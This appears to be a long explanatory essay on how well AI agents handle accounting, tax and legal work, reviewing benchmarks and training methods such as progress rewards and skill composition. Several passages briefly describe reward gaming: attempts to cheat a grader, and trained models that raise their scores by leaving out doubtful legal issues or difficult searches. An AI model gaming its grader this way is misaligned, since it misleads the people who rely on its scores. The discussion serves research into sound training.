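A bookkeeping mistake can carry into later months, because each month starts with the previous month's closing balances. AccountingBench (2025) tests for this. Penrose Labs, which made the benchmark, had models close the books of a real company that sells software subscriptions, using a year of its financial data, and compared the results with those of a certified accountant.

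After the first month, the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of the accountant's. Later they were off by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars, according to the Penrose findings quoted in Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)*. Adding a 1% error in the same direction each month would have produced a total error of about 12% after twelve months, so the models probably made larger errors in later months. This fits Penrose's description of their behaviour as erratic.

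The good first month suggests that the models knew the basic procedures. They may have gone wrong later because they were working from their own earlier mistakes, or because a later month contained a kind of transaction that they couldn't handle. A fairly simple way to separate these explanations would be to give the models the accountant's opening balances every month, so that errors from earlier months could no longer build up. Any months that still went badly could then be checked for unusual transactions. Penrose tested models from 2025, so current ones may well stay accurate for longer.

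### Problems that nobody points out

OccuBench (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct comparison of normal and abnormal conditions because it runs the same tasks under both. It contains 382 tasks covering 100 work situations, from expense audits to emergency triage. A second language model simulates the workplace software, generating a response each time the tested model uses a tool.

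Hu and colleagues inject faults by instructing this simulator to return bad responses. By default, each task has two faults, each lasting for two uses of a tool, and the tested model can get the correct data by asking again. An explicit fault is an error message, such as a timeout. An implicit fault looks like a normal response but contains empty fields, outdated values or only the first items on a list. An accounting equivalent would be a search for unpaid invoices that returns only two of the nine, with no sign that the others exist.

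| Condition | Average of nine models | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No faults | 67.5% | 72.3% | 71.5% |
| Explicit faults | 62.6% | 73.3% | 68.1% |
| Implicit faults | 53.4% | 63.1% | 53.9% |
| Both kinds mixed | 54.4% | 65.2% | 63.9% |

Explicit faults lowered the models' performance by an average of 5 percentage points, and implicit ones lowered it by 14. Hu and colleagues conclude that implicit faults are also harder than the mixture, but those averages differ by only one point, and five of the nine models did worse on the mixture. The difference between explicit and implicit faults is much clearer, and missing professional knowledge can't easily explain it because the tasks are the same. The models mostly handle errors that a tool reports, but often don't check whether a normal-looking response is complete.

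Models also skipped checks when there were no faults. In one task, a delivery vehicle had to keep its battery above 15% at all times. DeepSeek V3.2 read that the battery was at 28%, drove off, and recharged only after arriving with 12.5%. Claude Opus 4.6 had the same information and recharged before leaving.

The simulated workplaces cause some of the failures in tests like these, which makes the results less reliable. Eight models averaged 29.3% when GPT-5.2 simulated the software, compared with 67.9% under the usual simulator. In an emergency-room task, GPT-5.2 invented two empty rooms, and the tested model failed because it sent a patient to one of them. Hu and colleagues also advise against relying on simulation alone for work that has to be correct to the cent, which includes most accounting.

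Tax advice offers more realistic examples of problems that nobody points out. In October, Surge AI, which sells training data, published *DAYJOB* (2026), a test with 50 tax assignments and 1,789 files. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed 10.8% of its attempts. An attempt passes only if it meets at least 95% of the criteria, so the figure isn't comparable with the 56.4% in APEX-Accounting. It is better compared with the 9.5% of attempts there in which Claude Fable 5 got everything right.

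One assignment concerns Anna, who moved out of her flat in August 2024 and wants to know whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. American sellers can exclude up to $250,000 of profit from tax if they have lived in the home for at least two of the five years before the sale. Anna qualifies on either date, but if she waits past about the end of August 2027, she will have lived there for less than two of the previous five years and could lose the exclusion. OpenAI's Astra didn't mention this deadline in any of its five attempts, while Anthropic's Opus mentioned it in all five.

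Astra applied the two-year rule correctly to both dates but didn't work out when the rule would stop applying. Astra did this zero times out of five and Opus five out of five, which suggests a consistent difference in behavior rather than a random slip. We would expect this if Astra's training had seldom rewarded advice beyond the question asked, but the result doesn't show what the training contained. Opus isn't generally the more careful adviser, however. In another assignment, Opus 5.5 told a separating couple that they weren't legally married and based its advice about their retirement accounts on that claim, which Surge AI presents as an unverified assumption.

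Surge AI's headline pass rate, like APEX-Accounting's overall score, combines results on ordinary and exceptional issues. Matched pairs of tasks, like the open-month and closed-month invoices, would separate the two. For example, Anna's flat could be sold in July 2027 in one task and in October 2027 in the other.

### Legal work

In November 2025, Scale AI, another company that sells training data, released *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), a test of 1,100 law and finance questions collected from 182 professionals. Each question has a rubric with 10 to 30 criteria, some of which subtract points for harmful or irrelevant advice. The best scores were 0.50 out of 1 in law and 0.51 in finance. On the hard subsets, they were 0.37 and 0.39.

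Akyürek and colleagues ranked the questions by the average score of the 20 models they tested and called the lower half "hard", which guarantees low scores on that half. If the same model led on both the full set and the hard half, its score on the easier half would have been about 0.63 in both fields. The gap of roughly 0.25 between the halves therefore doesn't measure how models do on rare cases. Either half can contain common questions, such as one about a divorce, and rare ones, such as an exotic question about shipping law.

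Missing facts were apparently only part of the problem. Web search raised the scores of two of the three models tested with it, yet none got above 0.40 on the hard subsets. This is weaker evidence than it would be for ordinary legal research, because the professionals wrote questions that a model should be able to answer without looking anything up. Akyürek and colleagues report that models commonly made wrong judgements or reached correct conclusions through incomplete reasoning. Scale AI's *Professional Reasoning Benchmark* also lists the handling of uncertainty as a weakness, which matters most in disputed cases, where a good lawyer would say that the law is unclear.

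The models behind those scores are now old, and newer tests grade finished work instead of answers to questions. Harvey LAB, a test from a company that sells AI software to law firms, has 1,749 tasks, such as writing memos and marking up contracts, in 24 areas of practice. In November 2026 the best score Mercor listed for it was 27.4%, by Gemini 4 Argon. On RedlineBench, a test of contract negotiation over several rounds, Grok 4.7 led with 49.5%. Yet on APEX-Agents, which includes corporate law alongside banking and consulting, the best score was 84.2%. These differences probably come from the choice of tasks and how they are marked at least as much as from anything about law.

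Models score lowest on GDPx, a test that the research firm SemiAnalysis released in November 2026. Nearly every model scored 0% in both law and finance, according to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*. Tasks have a default time limit of eight hours, and in the finance example the model has to find the relevant facts about a company takeover in some 2,000 files. Any of the four causes could lead to a score of zero on such a task. Scores of zero also can't be used to tell whether exceptions are harder than routine work, because the model has failed at both.

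### Exceptions and training data

Better reporting could solve part of the problem. While building APEX-Accounting, Benchek and colleagues kept a register of every contradiction they planted in the files, but they break down their results by task type. They could instead use the register to score the criteria that depend on a planted contradiction separately from the rest. These scores would be closer to worst-slice accuracy than anything in the published tables, although they would still mix many kinds of exception.

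Tracing these failures to gaps in training coverage is harder, because developers don't publish which tasks their models trained on. If a model misses the addendum at the law firm, its training may have included no such cases, which would be a reason to widen coverage. Or it may have included hundreds with little effect, which would be a reason to change the graders or the training method.

High scores are just as hard to interpret. Mercor keeps its test tasks private so that nobody can train on them, but it also sells more than 50,000 training tasks made by the same network of experts. A developer could buy month-end reconciliations that closely resemble those in the test. If one did, part of the rise from 56.4% to 71.5% might come from practice on similar tasks.

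## Why does practice on subtasks matter?

Closing a month's accounts takes many steps, and a mistake in any of them can spoil the result. If a model practises only on the whole job, one weak step can ruin most of its attempts, and if it almost never succeeds, it gets almost no reward to learn from. Practising the steps separately could solve both problems, provided the model can then combine them.

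### The arithmetic of a long job

If a job has 20 steps and a model gets each one right 98% of the time, it gets the whole job right 0.98^20 = 67% of the time. If one step has a success rate of only 60%, this falls to 0.98^19 × 0.60 = 41%. Halving the error rate on the other 19 steps would raise the figure only to 50%, while bringing the weak step up to 98% would restore it to 67%. So it helps to find the weak step and practise it.

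This calculation assumes that mistakes are independent, so that an error in one step makes an error in another neither more nor less likely. Without that assumption, 20 steps that are each 98% reliable could give an overall success rate anywhere from 60%, if no attempt contains two mistakes, to 98%, if all the mistakes fall in the same few attempts. Real mistakes seem to cluster. If Claude Fable 5's mistakes on the APEX-Accounting criteria had been independent, only about 0.564^13.7 = 0.04% of its attempts would have been fully correct, but 9.5% were. This is presumably partly because some tasks are much easier than others.

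The formula also assumes that every mistake is final, but a bookkeeper who sees that two balances don't match can go back and look for the error. Suppose checks catch half of all mistakes, never raise a false alarm, and lead to a second try that succeeds as often as the first. The success rate of each 98% step then rises to 98.98%, and that of the 60% step rises to 72%. The job with the weak step now succeeds 59% of the time instead of 41%, and the job without it succeeds 81% of the time instead of 67%. Checking is a particularly valuable subtask to practise because it helps with every other step. It helps less with mistakes that are hard to undo, such as a payment to the wrong account.

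### Why whole jobs teach nothing at first

A model that gets each of 20 steps right 86% of the time gets the whole job right only 5% of the time. If the grader scores only the finished job, the model gets no credit for the steps it got right in the other 95% of attempts.

A GRPO group gives no update if all its rollouts fail. If each rollout succeeds with probability p, a group of G rollouts has a (1 − p)^G chance of this happening. With G = 8, that is 66% at p = 0.05 and 92% at p = 0.01. Larger groups help, but even with 128 rollouts per task, 28% of groups would give no update at p = 0.01.

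The model doesn't learn much from a single success in a group of eight either. The average reward is 0.125, so the successful rollout gets +0.875 and each failure gets −0.125, before any scaling. A failed rollout with 19 correct steps gets the same penalty as one that went wrong immediately.

If each step were a task of its own, the model would succeed 86% of the time. All eight rollouts would earn the same reward in about 30% of the groups, so the other 70% would give an update, compared with 34% for the whole job. Each rollout would also be much shorter.

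*TEV* (Hu, Pramanick and colleagues, 2026) shows how bad the problem can be. One of its tasks is to rebuild a retailer's database from six months of messy records. Two models, one untrained and one trained, each did eight rollouts on each of 12 versions of this task. None of the 192 rollouts earned the reward for a finished job, so with that reward alone, the model would have learned nothing from any of the 24 groups of eight. Yet the rollouts differed a lot in how far they got, and one had built a complete database but run out of room before submitting it.

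### Training the missing skill

Developers have to find the weak steps before they can build tasks for them. *TRACE* (Kang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) automates this search. A model attempts a set of tasks, and a second language model compares the successful attempts with the failed ones. The second model lists capabilities, such as finding the right customer record, then notes for each attempt which capabilities the task needed and whether the first model used them.

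The system keeps a capability if it passes two tests. In attempts at tasks that need the capability, it must be missing at least 20 percentage points more often when the model fails than when it succeeds. It must also be missing in at least 10% of all failures. The first test removes capabilities that are missing almost as often in successful attempts, since their absence doesn't explain much about why the model fails.

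Next, a language model writes a small environment for each remaining capability. Each environment keeps the tools and rules of the original setting but generates new tasks that depend mainly on that capability, and a program grades attempts at them. The system then uses GRPO to train one adapter per capability. An adapter is a set of extra weights, here about 5% of the model's size, that developers can switch on and off. For each new task, the original model reads a description of each capability and chooses one adapter or none.

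Kang and colleagues tested this on 164 customer-service tasks for airlines and shops, from a benchmark called τ2-Bench.

| Method | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 32.9% |
| GRPO on the benchmark's whole tasks | 37.8% |
| Describing the capabilities in the model's instructions | 39.6% |
| One adapter, trained on one capability | 40.3% |
| One adapter, trained on all four capabilities | 40.9% |
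| Four adapters, one chosen for each task | 47.0% |

Practice on the missing skills worked better than the same number of training iterations on whole tasks. One of the four skills was checking preconditions, which a model has to do before it posts an invoice to a month that may be closed. However, training one adapter on all four skills was hardly better than training it on one skill, so the best result depended on using a separate adapter for each skill. The gap between the last two rows is only ten tasks and could be partly due to chance. The result also doesn't show that the skills combine, since only one adapter is active at a time.

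The method suits common weaknesses better than edge cases. If closed months caused 3% of a model's failures, the 10% threshold would exclude them unless the analysis grouped them with other skipped checks. The method also can't diagnose a job that the model always fails, because it needs some successful attempts for comparison. Kang and colleagues diagnosed the weaknesses and measured the gain on the same benchmark, so the gain is evidence that targeted practice repairs known weaknesses, but weaker evidence about unfamiliar cases.

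### Rewarding progress through the job

TEV keeps the whole job as the task but also rewards partial progress. To measure that progress, Hu and colleagues build each task backwards. A program first generates a complete, correct set of records and a graph of how the job's stages depend on each other. It then writes the records into ordinary files and damages them in known ways, such as duplicating some entries and deleting others. The model gets only the damaged files and the instructions. The program has the correct version of the files for each stage, so it can measure progress after every turn without a human or a language model as judge.

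The measure of progress is

Φ(s) = Σ w_v m_v(s),

where s is the current state of the files and w_v is the weight of stage v, with weights that add up to 1. Each stage has its own score between 0 and 1, and m_v(s) is the lowest score among stage v and all the stages it depends on. The reward for a rollout that ends in state s_T is

R = 1 (if the finished job passes) + λΦ(s_T), with λ = 0.25.

A bank reconciliation with made-up weights and scores shows how this works.

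| Stage | Depends on | Weight | Own score | Score that counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Import the bank statement | nothing | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Match payments to invoices | import | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Convert foreign payments | import | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Calculate the final balance | all of the above | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Here Φ = 0.20 + 0.24 + 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.69, and the reward is 0.25 × 0.69 = 0.17. The final balance is correct, perhaps because the model copied it from the bank statement, but it earns only half credit because the conversion behind it is half wrong. A rollout that imported the statement and then stopped would have Φ = 0.2 and a reward of 0.05. Neither rollout passes, but their rewards now differ, so training on the group updates the model.

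The training also scores each turn separately, comparing the progress made from that turn on with the progress other rollouts made from the same turn. So if a turn overwrites a correct table, that lowers the turn's score.

Hu and colleagues built 1,170 environments, mostly for computing and mathematics, choosing their features using a covering array, a compact list of feature combinations. They trained Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, on these environments, then tested it on parts of Agents' Last Exam, the benchmark they had built the training tasks for, and parts of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark they had not targeted.

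| Test | Tasks | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam, per attempt | 18 | 12% | 16% |
| Agents' Last Exam, solved at least once in five attempts | 18 | 17% | 28% |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0, per attempt | 22 | 9% | 14% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, per attempt | 18 | 4% | 10% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (shorter jobs), per attempt | 89 | 76.4% | 79.4% |

The trained model solved five of the 18 tasks (28%), compared with three before training. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 also scored 28%, but they averaged that per attempt, so they solved the tasks much more reliably than the trained model.

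The gains in the table come from new tasks and the progress reward together. To isolate the reward's effect, Hu and colleagues trained a smaller model on the same tasks with and without it. The model's average score, which includes partial credit, stayed at 0.25 when only finished jobs were rewarded and rose to 0.29 with the progress reward. With the progress reward, the number of tasks it solved at least once in five attempts also rose from one to two, and each training step took about half as much computing. This fits the argument about groups that give no update, but one additional task out of 18 is weak evidence.

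None of the training results are for accounting, although Hu and colleagues built a sample environment to show that their method can produce accounting tasks. In this environment, a fictional company's cash for 2025 appears in its filings five times, with four different values (230, 239, 243 and 246 million dollars). A policy document states which source takes precedence, and the correct value is 246 million. The other values also don't match the cash-flow statement, which a model can check. A program can therefore grade some edge cases step by step, at least where a written rule determines the answer.

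### Rewarding each issue in a judgment

Legal reasoning is harder to check with a program. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (Lee, On and colleagues, 2025) uses court judgments as the answer key. Its data set, LEGIT, contains 24,406 Korean civil and administrative judgments from LBOX, a legal database company that employs one of the researchers. A language model turned each judgment into a tree of issues. In one case, the main question is whether an insurer has to pay after a death. That depends on whether the death was an insured accident, which depends on whether the event was sudden, fortuitous and external.

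The model being tested gets the facts and has to predict the court's order and explain its reasoning. A correct order earns 5 of the 10 possible points. If the tree has N issues below the main question, the model earns 2/N points for each issue it discusses and another 3/N if it also reaches the court's conclusion on that issue.

Lee and colleagues trained Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, with this score as the reward. Its average on 300 test cases rose from 4.02 to 4.77, close to the 4.82 of a model almost seven times its size. With a reward for the final order alone, it reached 4.31. Half of each score depends on the final order, so the scores don't measure the quality of the reasoning by itself. More surprisingly, the model also predicted the final order more accurately when the reward included the issues than when it covered only the final order. Lee and colleagues ran each kind of training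 only once, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

The trained model reached more correct conclusions but discussed fewer issues. Discussing an issue never loses points directly, but Lee and colleagues' explanation is that a wrong conclusion on a small issue tends to cause errors in the conclusions that depend on it. For example, in a case with six issues, discussing a doubtful one earns 0.33 points, plus 0.5 if the conclusion is right. If the model has a 30% chance of being right, the expected gain is 0.48 points. If a muddled discussion also makes a correct final order 10 percentage points less likely, the expected loss is 0.5 points, so training favours leaving the issue out.

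This matters for edge cases because the doubtful issues are often the unusual ones. A model trained this way to give tax advice might answer the question asked more accurately but be less likely to mention a deadline the client hasn't noticed. A larger reward for coverage might prevent this, but it could also lead the model to list every conceivable issue. Giving the model relevant laws to read raised its score less than training did, by about 0.4 points, but improved both coverage and correctness.

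Yang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *LegalEvolver*, reward an earlier step, the search for relevant law. Suppose a defendant borrows someone's phone and runs off with it. A search for the elements of fraud misses the central question, which is whether the victim meant to hand the phone over for good. Their system compares successful and failed attempts at the same case, identifies what made the better searches better, and turns this into rubrics for grading new searches. It updates the rubrics as the model improves, which they report works better than keeping them fixed. The search reward is an average over all searches in an attempt, so one excellent search scores as high as five equally good ones. As with LEGIT, a model could therefore raise its score by skipping difficult searches, though the separate reward for a correct judgment limits this.

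### Do separately learned steps combine?

Experiments on combining skills appear to contradict one another, partly because some train models on single steps and others on short combinations. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches directly, using exercises with lists and other data structures. A single-step task might be to insert the number 4 at a certain position in a list. A combined task might be to insert one number, delete another, insert a third, and then give the final list.

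One study trained one copy of a small model on single steps and another on combinations of 5 to 10 steps, for the same number of training updates, and tested both on problems of up to 30 steps. Practice on single steps usually improved performance on single steps but helped little with combinations, especially those that mixed insertions and deletions. Practice on combinations improved both. The difference was largest when the model had to work on several branches and merge the results. On these problems, all the copies were nearly perfect on single steps, but the score of the copy trained only on single steps soon fell to almost zero on combinations as the problems grew. A small test with ordinary software tools, comparing requests that need one tool call with requests that need several, showed the same pattern.

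The comparison somewhat favors multi-step training, because a rollout with 5 to 10 operations contains more practice than a rollout with one. But the extra practice can't easily explain the failure on branching problems, where performance on single steps was already close to perfect.

In He and colleagues' mathematical explanation, the probability of failing a job is at most C × ε, where ε is the average error rate in separate practice and C measures how well that practice covers the situations that arise during the job. If the model can complete the job at all, C is at least the number of steps. With 20 steps, a 2% error rate and perfectly matched practice, the probability of failure is at most 20 × 0.02 = 40%, so the success rate is at least 60%, as before.

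If the practice is badly matched to the job, the limit gives no useful guarantee. Suppose 5% of practice invoices involve records that someone has already corrected, and a model gets 40% of these wrong and all the others right. Its average accuracy is 98%. In a real month-end, ten of the 20 steps might involve such records, because earlier steps have changed them. The model would then complete the job only 0.6^10 = 0.6% of the time, rather than the 67% expected from 98% accuracy on each step. Here C is 10/0.05 = 200, so the formula doesn't rule out failure every time. Practice on steps therefore needs to include records that other steps have changed.

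It is easier to infer a model's success on a subtask from its success on whole jobs than the reverse. If a mistake in the first step always ruins the job, a model that completes 90% of its jobs must get the first step right at least 90% of the time.

*OMEGA* (2025) reports a similar weakness in mathematics. After reinforcement learning on two separate skills, models often scored above 69% on each, but in almost all cases they failed on problems that needed both. They could combine the skills only when the two were closely related and the model had practised both thoroughly.

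Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, are more optimistic. Their tasks use functions that transform text, and a combined task feeds the output of one function into another. The published data sets include 500,000 tasks that use a single function (level 1), 500,000 that combine two (level 2), and a test set at level 8. The researchers found that reinforcement learning taught the model to combine functions it already knew. This ability carried over to a different kind of task in which the model had not practised combinations, provided it had already learned the individual skills that task required. Training the model to predict the same data as text had neither effect.

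*Composition-RL* (2026) tests whether practice on short combinations of mathematics problems helps with longer ones. It links the problems so that solving the second requires the answer to the first. The table compares accuracy on three-part problems after training on ordinary problems and after training that included two-part ones.

| Model size (billions of weights) | Ordinary problems | With two-part problems |
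|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8 | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| 14 | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30 | 58.5% | 78.4% |

These are large gains, and they're consistent with the findings of He and colleagues, since the better models had practised combining.

Even then, some combinations remain difficult. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studied Countdown, a puzzle in which a model combines given numbers to reach a target. After reinforcement learning, the models could solve puzzles with more numbers than in training and with new arrangements of operations. But they learned balanced expressions such as (a + b) × (c + d) first, and continued to struggle when most of the operations were on the right side of the expression, as in a − (b ÷ (c − d)). An accounting model might likewise handle most new combinations of familiar steps and still fail on a particular arrangement.

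*Select and Improve* (2026) conflicts more directly with Yuan and colleagues. It used algebra problems with several parts, where each part depends on the answer to the previous one. Reinforcement learning on problems with three to five parts produced substantial gains if the model had first imitated solutions to two-part problems, but no gains if it had seen only single parts.

The difference may come from how hard the first combinations were. If a model solves each part of a problem 50% of the time, and the parts are independent, it would solve two parts in a row 25% of the time but five only 3% of the time. In a group of eight rollouts, all eight would fail 10% of the time on the two-part problem and 78% of the time on the five-part one. Yuan and colleagues included two-function tasks in their reinforcement learning, so their model may have had enough early successes to learn from. Nobody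 seems to have tested this explanation, but it suggests a sensible order for practising accounting tasks, starting with single steps, then pairs that affect each other, such as choosing the accounting period and the exchange rate, and then the whole month-end.

### How graded steps can distort the work

If a rubric gives points for following the steps in the usual order, training may discourage a better method that skips some of them. TEV largely avoids this because its progress reward depends only on the state of the files, not on how they were produced. But the designer still decides which intermediate results count, so an unusual approach that fails near the end might earn less than a conventional one that stops halfway.

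Requiring a model to show intermediate results can also make its final answers less accurate. This happened in early trials by He and colleagues, possibly because the requirement restricted how the model could reason. Grading files that the model has to produce anyway probably does less harm.

Partial rewards can also go to work that looks advanced but is useless. To prevent this, Hu and colleagues admit an environment only if the untouched files and all 14 attempts to cheat the grader score zero. Progress must also reach 1 if and only if the final check accepts the work. The programs that measure progress and check the final result must share no code, so that an error in one doesn't carry over to the other. These checks matter because when every rollout in a group fails, only progress is rewarded, and a faulty grader would reinforce the wrong behaviour.

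Another safeguard is that a passing rollout earns 1.25 and a failing one earns at most 0.25. But a version of the model that passes more often doesn't always earn a higher average reward. A version that passes 10% of the time, with failures averaging 90% progress, can earn more on average than one that passes 20% of the time, with failures averaging 10% progress.

| Version | Reward from passes | Reward from failures | Average reward |
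|---|---|---|---|
| Passes 10% | 0.10 × 1.25 = 0.125 | 0.90 × 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.203 | 0.33 |
| Passes 20% | 0.20 × 1.25 = 0.25 | 0.80 × 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.02 | 0.27 |

Training would favour the first version, although it finishes the job half as often. Hu and colleagues show that with λ = 0.25 such a reversal is possible only if the pass rates differ by less than 20 percentage points. This limit doesn't rule out reversals early in training, when both rates are near zero, but at that stage partial progress may be the only route to finishing at all. A developer could reduce λ once the model passes often enough to learn from finished jobs, but Hu and colleagues kept it at 0.25 in every run.

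## Does training on more kinds of task help with unfamiliar ones?

Practice on short combinations of steps can prepare a model for longer versions of the same job. Developers also want training on many jobs to prepare a model for jobs it wasn't trained on, because building tasks for every job is too expensive. Experiments give fairly good evidence that training on more kinds of task helps with new kinds that resemble them. The evidence that it helps with professions outside the training set is much weaker.

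A fair test has to separate variety from quantity. Suppose one copy of a model practises on 1,000 invoices, and another on the same 1,000 invoices plus 1,000 bank reconciliations and 1,000 contract reviews. If the second copy is better at estimating unbilled costs, the reason could be that it practised on three kinds of task or that it practised three times as much. A cleaner comparison would give the second copy 1,000 tasks in total, about 333 of each kind, and the same amount of computing as the first.

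### More kinds of puzzle

The idea that variety helps is older than today's language models. In 2020, Cobbe and colleagues introduced Procgen, the video games with computer-generated levels on which Ghosh and colleagues later tested their algorithm. Programs trained on a few levels tended to memorise them, while programs trained on many coped better with new levels. But a new level is only a new instance of a familiar type of task, so this result doesn't show whether practice on many games helps with a new game.

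Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026), in *RLVE*, tested whether training language models on more kinds of problem helps them with new kinds. They wrote 400 small programs, each of which generates an unlimited supply of one kind of problem and checks the answers. The problems include sorting a list, completing a Sudoku and integrating a function. They call each program an environment, although it is closer to one kind of task than to a simulated workplace. They kept 50 of the 400 for testing and trained four models on sets of 1, 4, 16 and 256 of the others. Each larger set contained the smaller ones, and the training setup was the same for all of them.

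For all four models, accuracy on the 2,500 test problems rose consistently as the set of programs grew. Even one program can generate as many problems as training needs, so the improvement came from the variety of problems rather than their number. This makes the result the clearest evidence that breadth itself helps.

The design still has some weaknesses. It used only one set of each size, and the smallest contained a single puzzle, so the baseline depends on how much a model can learn from that puzzle. The same team also wrote the training and test problems on the same principles, and all of them have answers that a program can check. Some of the gain could come from general habits that earn reward in all 400, such as giving the answer in the required format.

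The difficulty of the tasks may matter too. The system makes a puzzle harder whenever the model gets at least 90% of its attempts right at the current top level, so a model that practises only one puzzle can reach harder versions of it than a model that divides its practice among 256. When Zeng and colleagues drew problems from a fixed range of difficulty, the 256 puzzles helped less, even though the range included every level that the models had reached. A model learns nothing from problems it always solves or always fails, so a varied task set probably helps much less if most of its tasks are too easy or too hard.

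Training on puzzles also helped a little with other tasks. Zeng and colleagues trained a small model on all 400 puzzles, and its average score on six tests of mathematics, programming and logic rose by 3.37 percentage points. A copy that kept training on its original data, with more than three times as much computing, gained 0.49 points. But the model had already stopped improving on that data before the experiment, so any new material might have helped.

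A better comparison started with a model that had not yet had this kind of training. One copy was trained on the puzzles and another on about 103,000 mathematics problems, with the same setup. The puzzle-trained copy finished about 2 points ahead and did better on programming, logic and most of the mathematics tests.

### More kinds of software

In *ENVFACTORY*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied tasks closer to office work. They used language models to build 85 simulated environments in seven areas, including finance, commerce and office software. They then trained three sizes of the open model Qwen3 on 50, 75 or all 85 environments, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with reinforcement learning. On BFCL, a general test of tool use, scores on multi-turn conversations rose with the number of environments for every model size.

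Xu and colleagues see diminishing returns, because the gain was larger from 50 to 75 environments than from 75 to 85. But the first step added 25 environments and the second only 10. If every environment were equally useful, the second gain would be 40% as large as the first. The larger sets also presumably contained more tasks, since Xu and colleagues made the smaller sets by leaving out whole environments. The experiment is therefore weak evidence both that variety helps and that its benefits diminish.

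Comparisons between projects suggest that the number of environments isn't a good predictor by itself.

| Training set | Environments | Tasks | BFCL score, 4-billion-weight model | BFCL score, 8-billion-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 33.5% | 41.3% |
| AWM | 526 | 3,315 | 40.8% | 42.3% |
| EnvScaler | 191 | 11,572 | 45.0% | 51.9% |
| EnvFactory | 85 | 2,575 | 48.5% | 49.0% |

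The project with the most environments gained the least. The projects also differ in their training methods and in how they build and check their environments, so we can't isolate the effect of breadth from the table. But the result is a reason to be cautious when a vendor advertises a large number of environments.

*DIVE* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) directly compared making training tasks more varied with adding more examples. Its tasks use 373 tools, some general-purpose and others for finance, biology, medicine and academic research, and each task comes with its own selection of 15 to 50 tools. Training on these tasks raised an 8-billion-weight model's score by an average of 22 points on nine benchmarks that differ from the training data. According to the conference abstract, at a fixed budget, adding variety consistently helped more on unfamiliar tests than adding examples did,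 even with a quarter as much data.

Chen and colleagues also trained a copy on an equal amount of web research, in which the model always had the same search and browsing tools. This copy did well on web research but improved little at other kinds of work, and sometimes got worse at them. They suggest that such training teaches a rigid routine of searching and browsing, which is the wrong approach when, for example, the model has to make a diagnosis and has a tool for looking up the patient.

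About 94% of the examples in this training were supervised, however. The main model learned to imitate 48,000 recorded solutions by a much larger model, then practised on 3,200 tasks with reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues report that reinforcement learning helped more when the data were more varied, but we can't tell from the 22-point gain how much of the benefit came from that stage. The training tools also included financial and medical ones, so a financial test would involve a new kind of task but not a new profession.

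### More kinds of harness

The software around a model, called the harness, can vary while the task stays the same. In *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Bai, Song and colleagues (2026) divided the harness into five parts: the opening instructions, the tools, the format of the tools' output, the handling of old context, and the working procedure. They made three versions of each part, which can be combined into 3^5 = 243 harnesses. One version of the tools, for instance, uses meaningless codes as names and adds tools that do nothing.

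They then chose 18 harnesses so that any two versions of different parts appear together in exactly two of them, and trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the same tasks, varying the number of harnesses. They tested it on 18 combinations not used in this training and on Claude Code, a commercial harness from Anthropic.

| Harnesses in training | ClawGym-Bench, new combinations | ClawGym-Bench, Claude Code | PinchBench, new combinations | PinchBench, Claude Code |
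|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.3 | 39.0 | 45.6 | 41.0 |
| 3, including every version once | 48.8 | 43.8 | 49.0 | 48.8 |
| 18, random | 47.9 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 48.7 |
| 18, balanced | 52.8 | 45.4 | 56.2 | 51.5 |

Both tests consist of general office and computer tasks. Every row used the same number of training steps, so the gains didn't come from longer training. The choice of harnesses mattered as well as the number. Three well-chosen harnesses did about as well as 18 random ones on three of the four measures, and the 18 balanced ones did best on all four.

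Training on all 243 harnesses gave worse results than training on the balanced 18, even though the 243 included the combinations used for testing. This may be because the model had too little practice with each harness. Training consisted of 300 steps with 16 groups of rollouts each, or 4,800 groups in total. That is about 267 groups per harness with 18 harnesses, but only about 20 with 243.

The table somewhat overstates the benefit of variety, because the single harness in the first row was a poor choice. Bai and colleagues also trained three copies of the model, each on a different single harness, and all three did better. Averaged over three benchmarks, the balanced set beat the original harness by 9.8 points on new combinations and 8.7 points on Claude Code, but it beat the best single harness by 5.1 and 1.1 points. A developer who picked a good harness would have gained little on Claude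 Code from adding the other 17.

The third benchmark, JobBench-Easy, is the only one in these experiments designed around professional work. In Claude Code, the untrained model scored 6.8, compared with 5.8 after training with the original harness and 14.8 after training with the balanced set. For a model with 30 billion weights, the scores were 7.0, 10.1 and 14.2. Training with varied harnesses seems to help with professional work too, at least for models this small. Such training helps a model use its skills in unfamiliar software, but it wouldn't teach the model when to reopen a closed month.

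### Practice in a single environment

In other experiments, training carried over poorly to other tasks. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained two sizes of an older Qwen model in one of five simple environments at a time, then tested each trained model in all five. The environments were a simulated online shop (WebShop), question answering with a search engine (SearchQA), a crafting game (TextCraft), a simulated household (ALFWorld), and a grid in which the model has to reach or move objects (BabyAI).

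| Trained in | Change there, 3 billion weights | Average change in the others | Change there, 7 billion weights | Average change in the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +72.6 | +6.3 | +57.9 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA | +18.1 | +4.7 | +14.9 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft | +59.4 | −0.7 | +47.3 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld | +78.6 | +4.9 | +65.4 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI | +24.7 | +1.4 | +21.8 | −3.2 |
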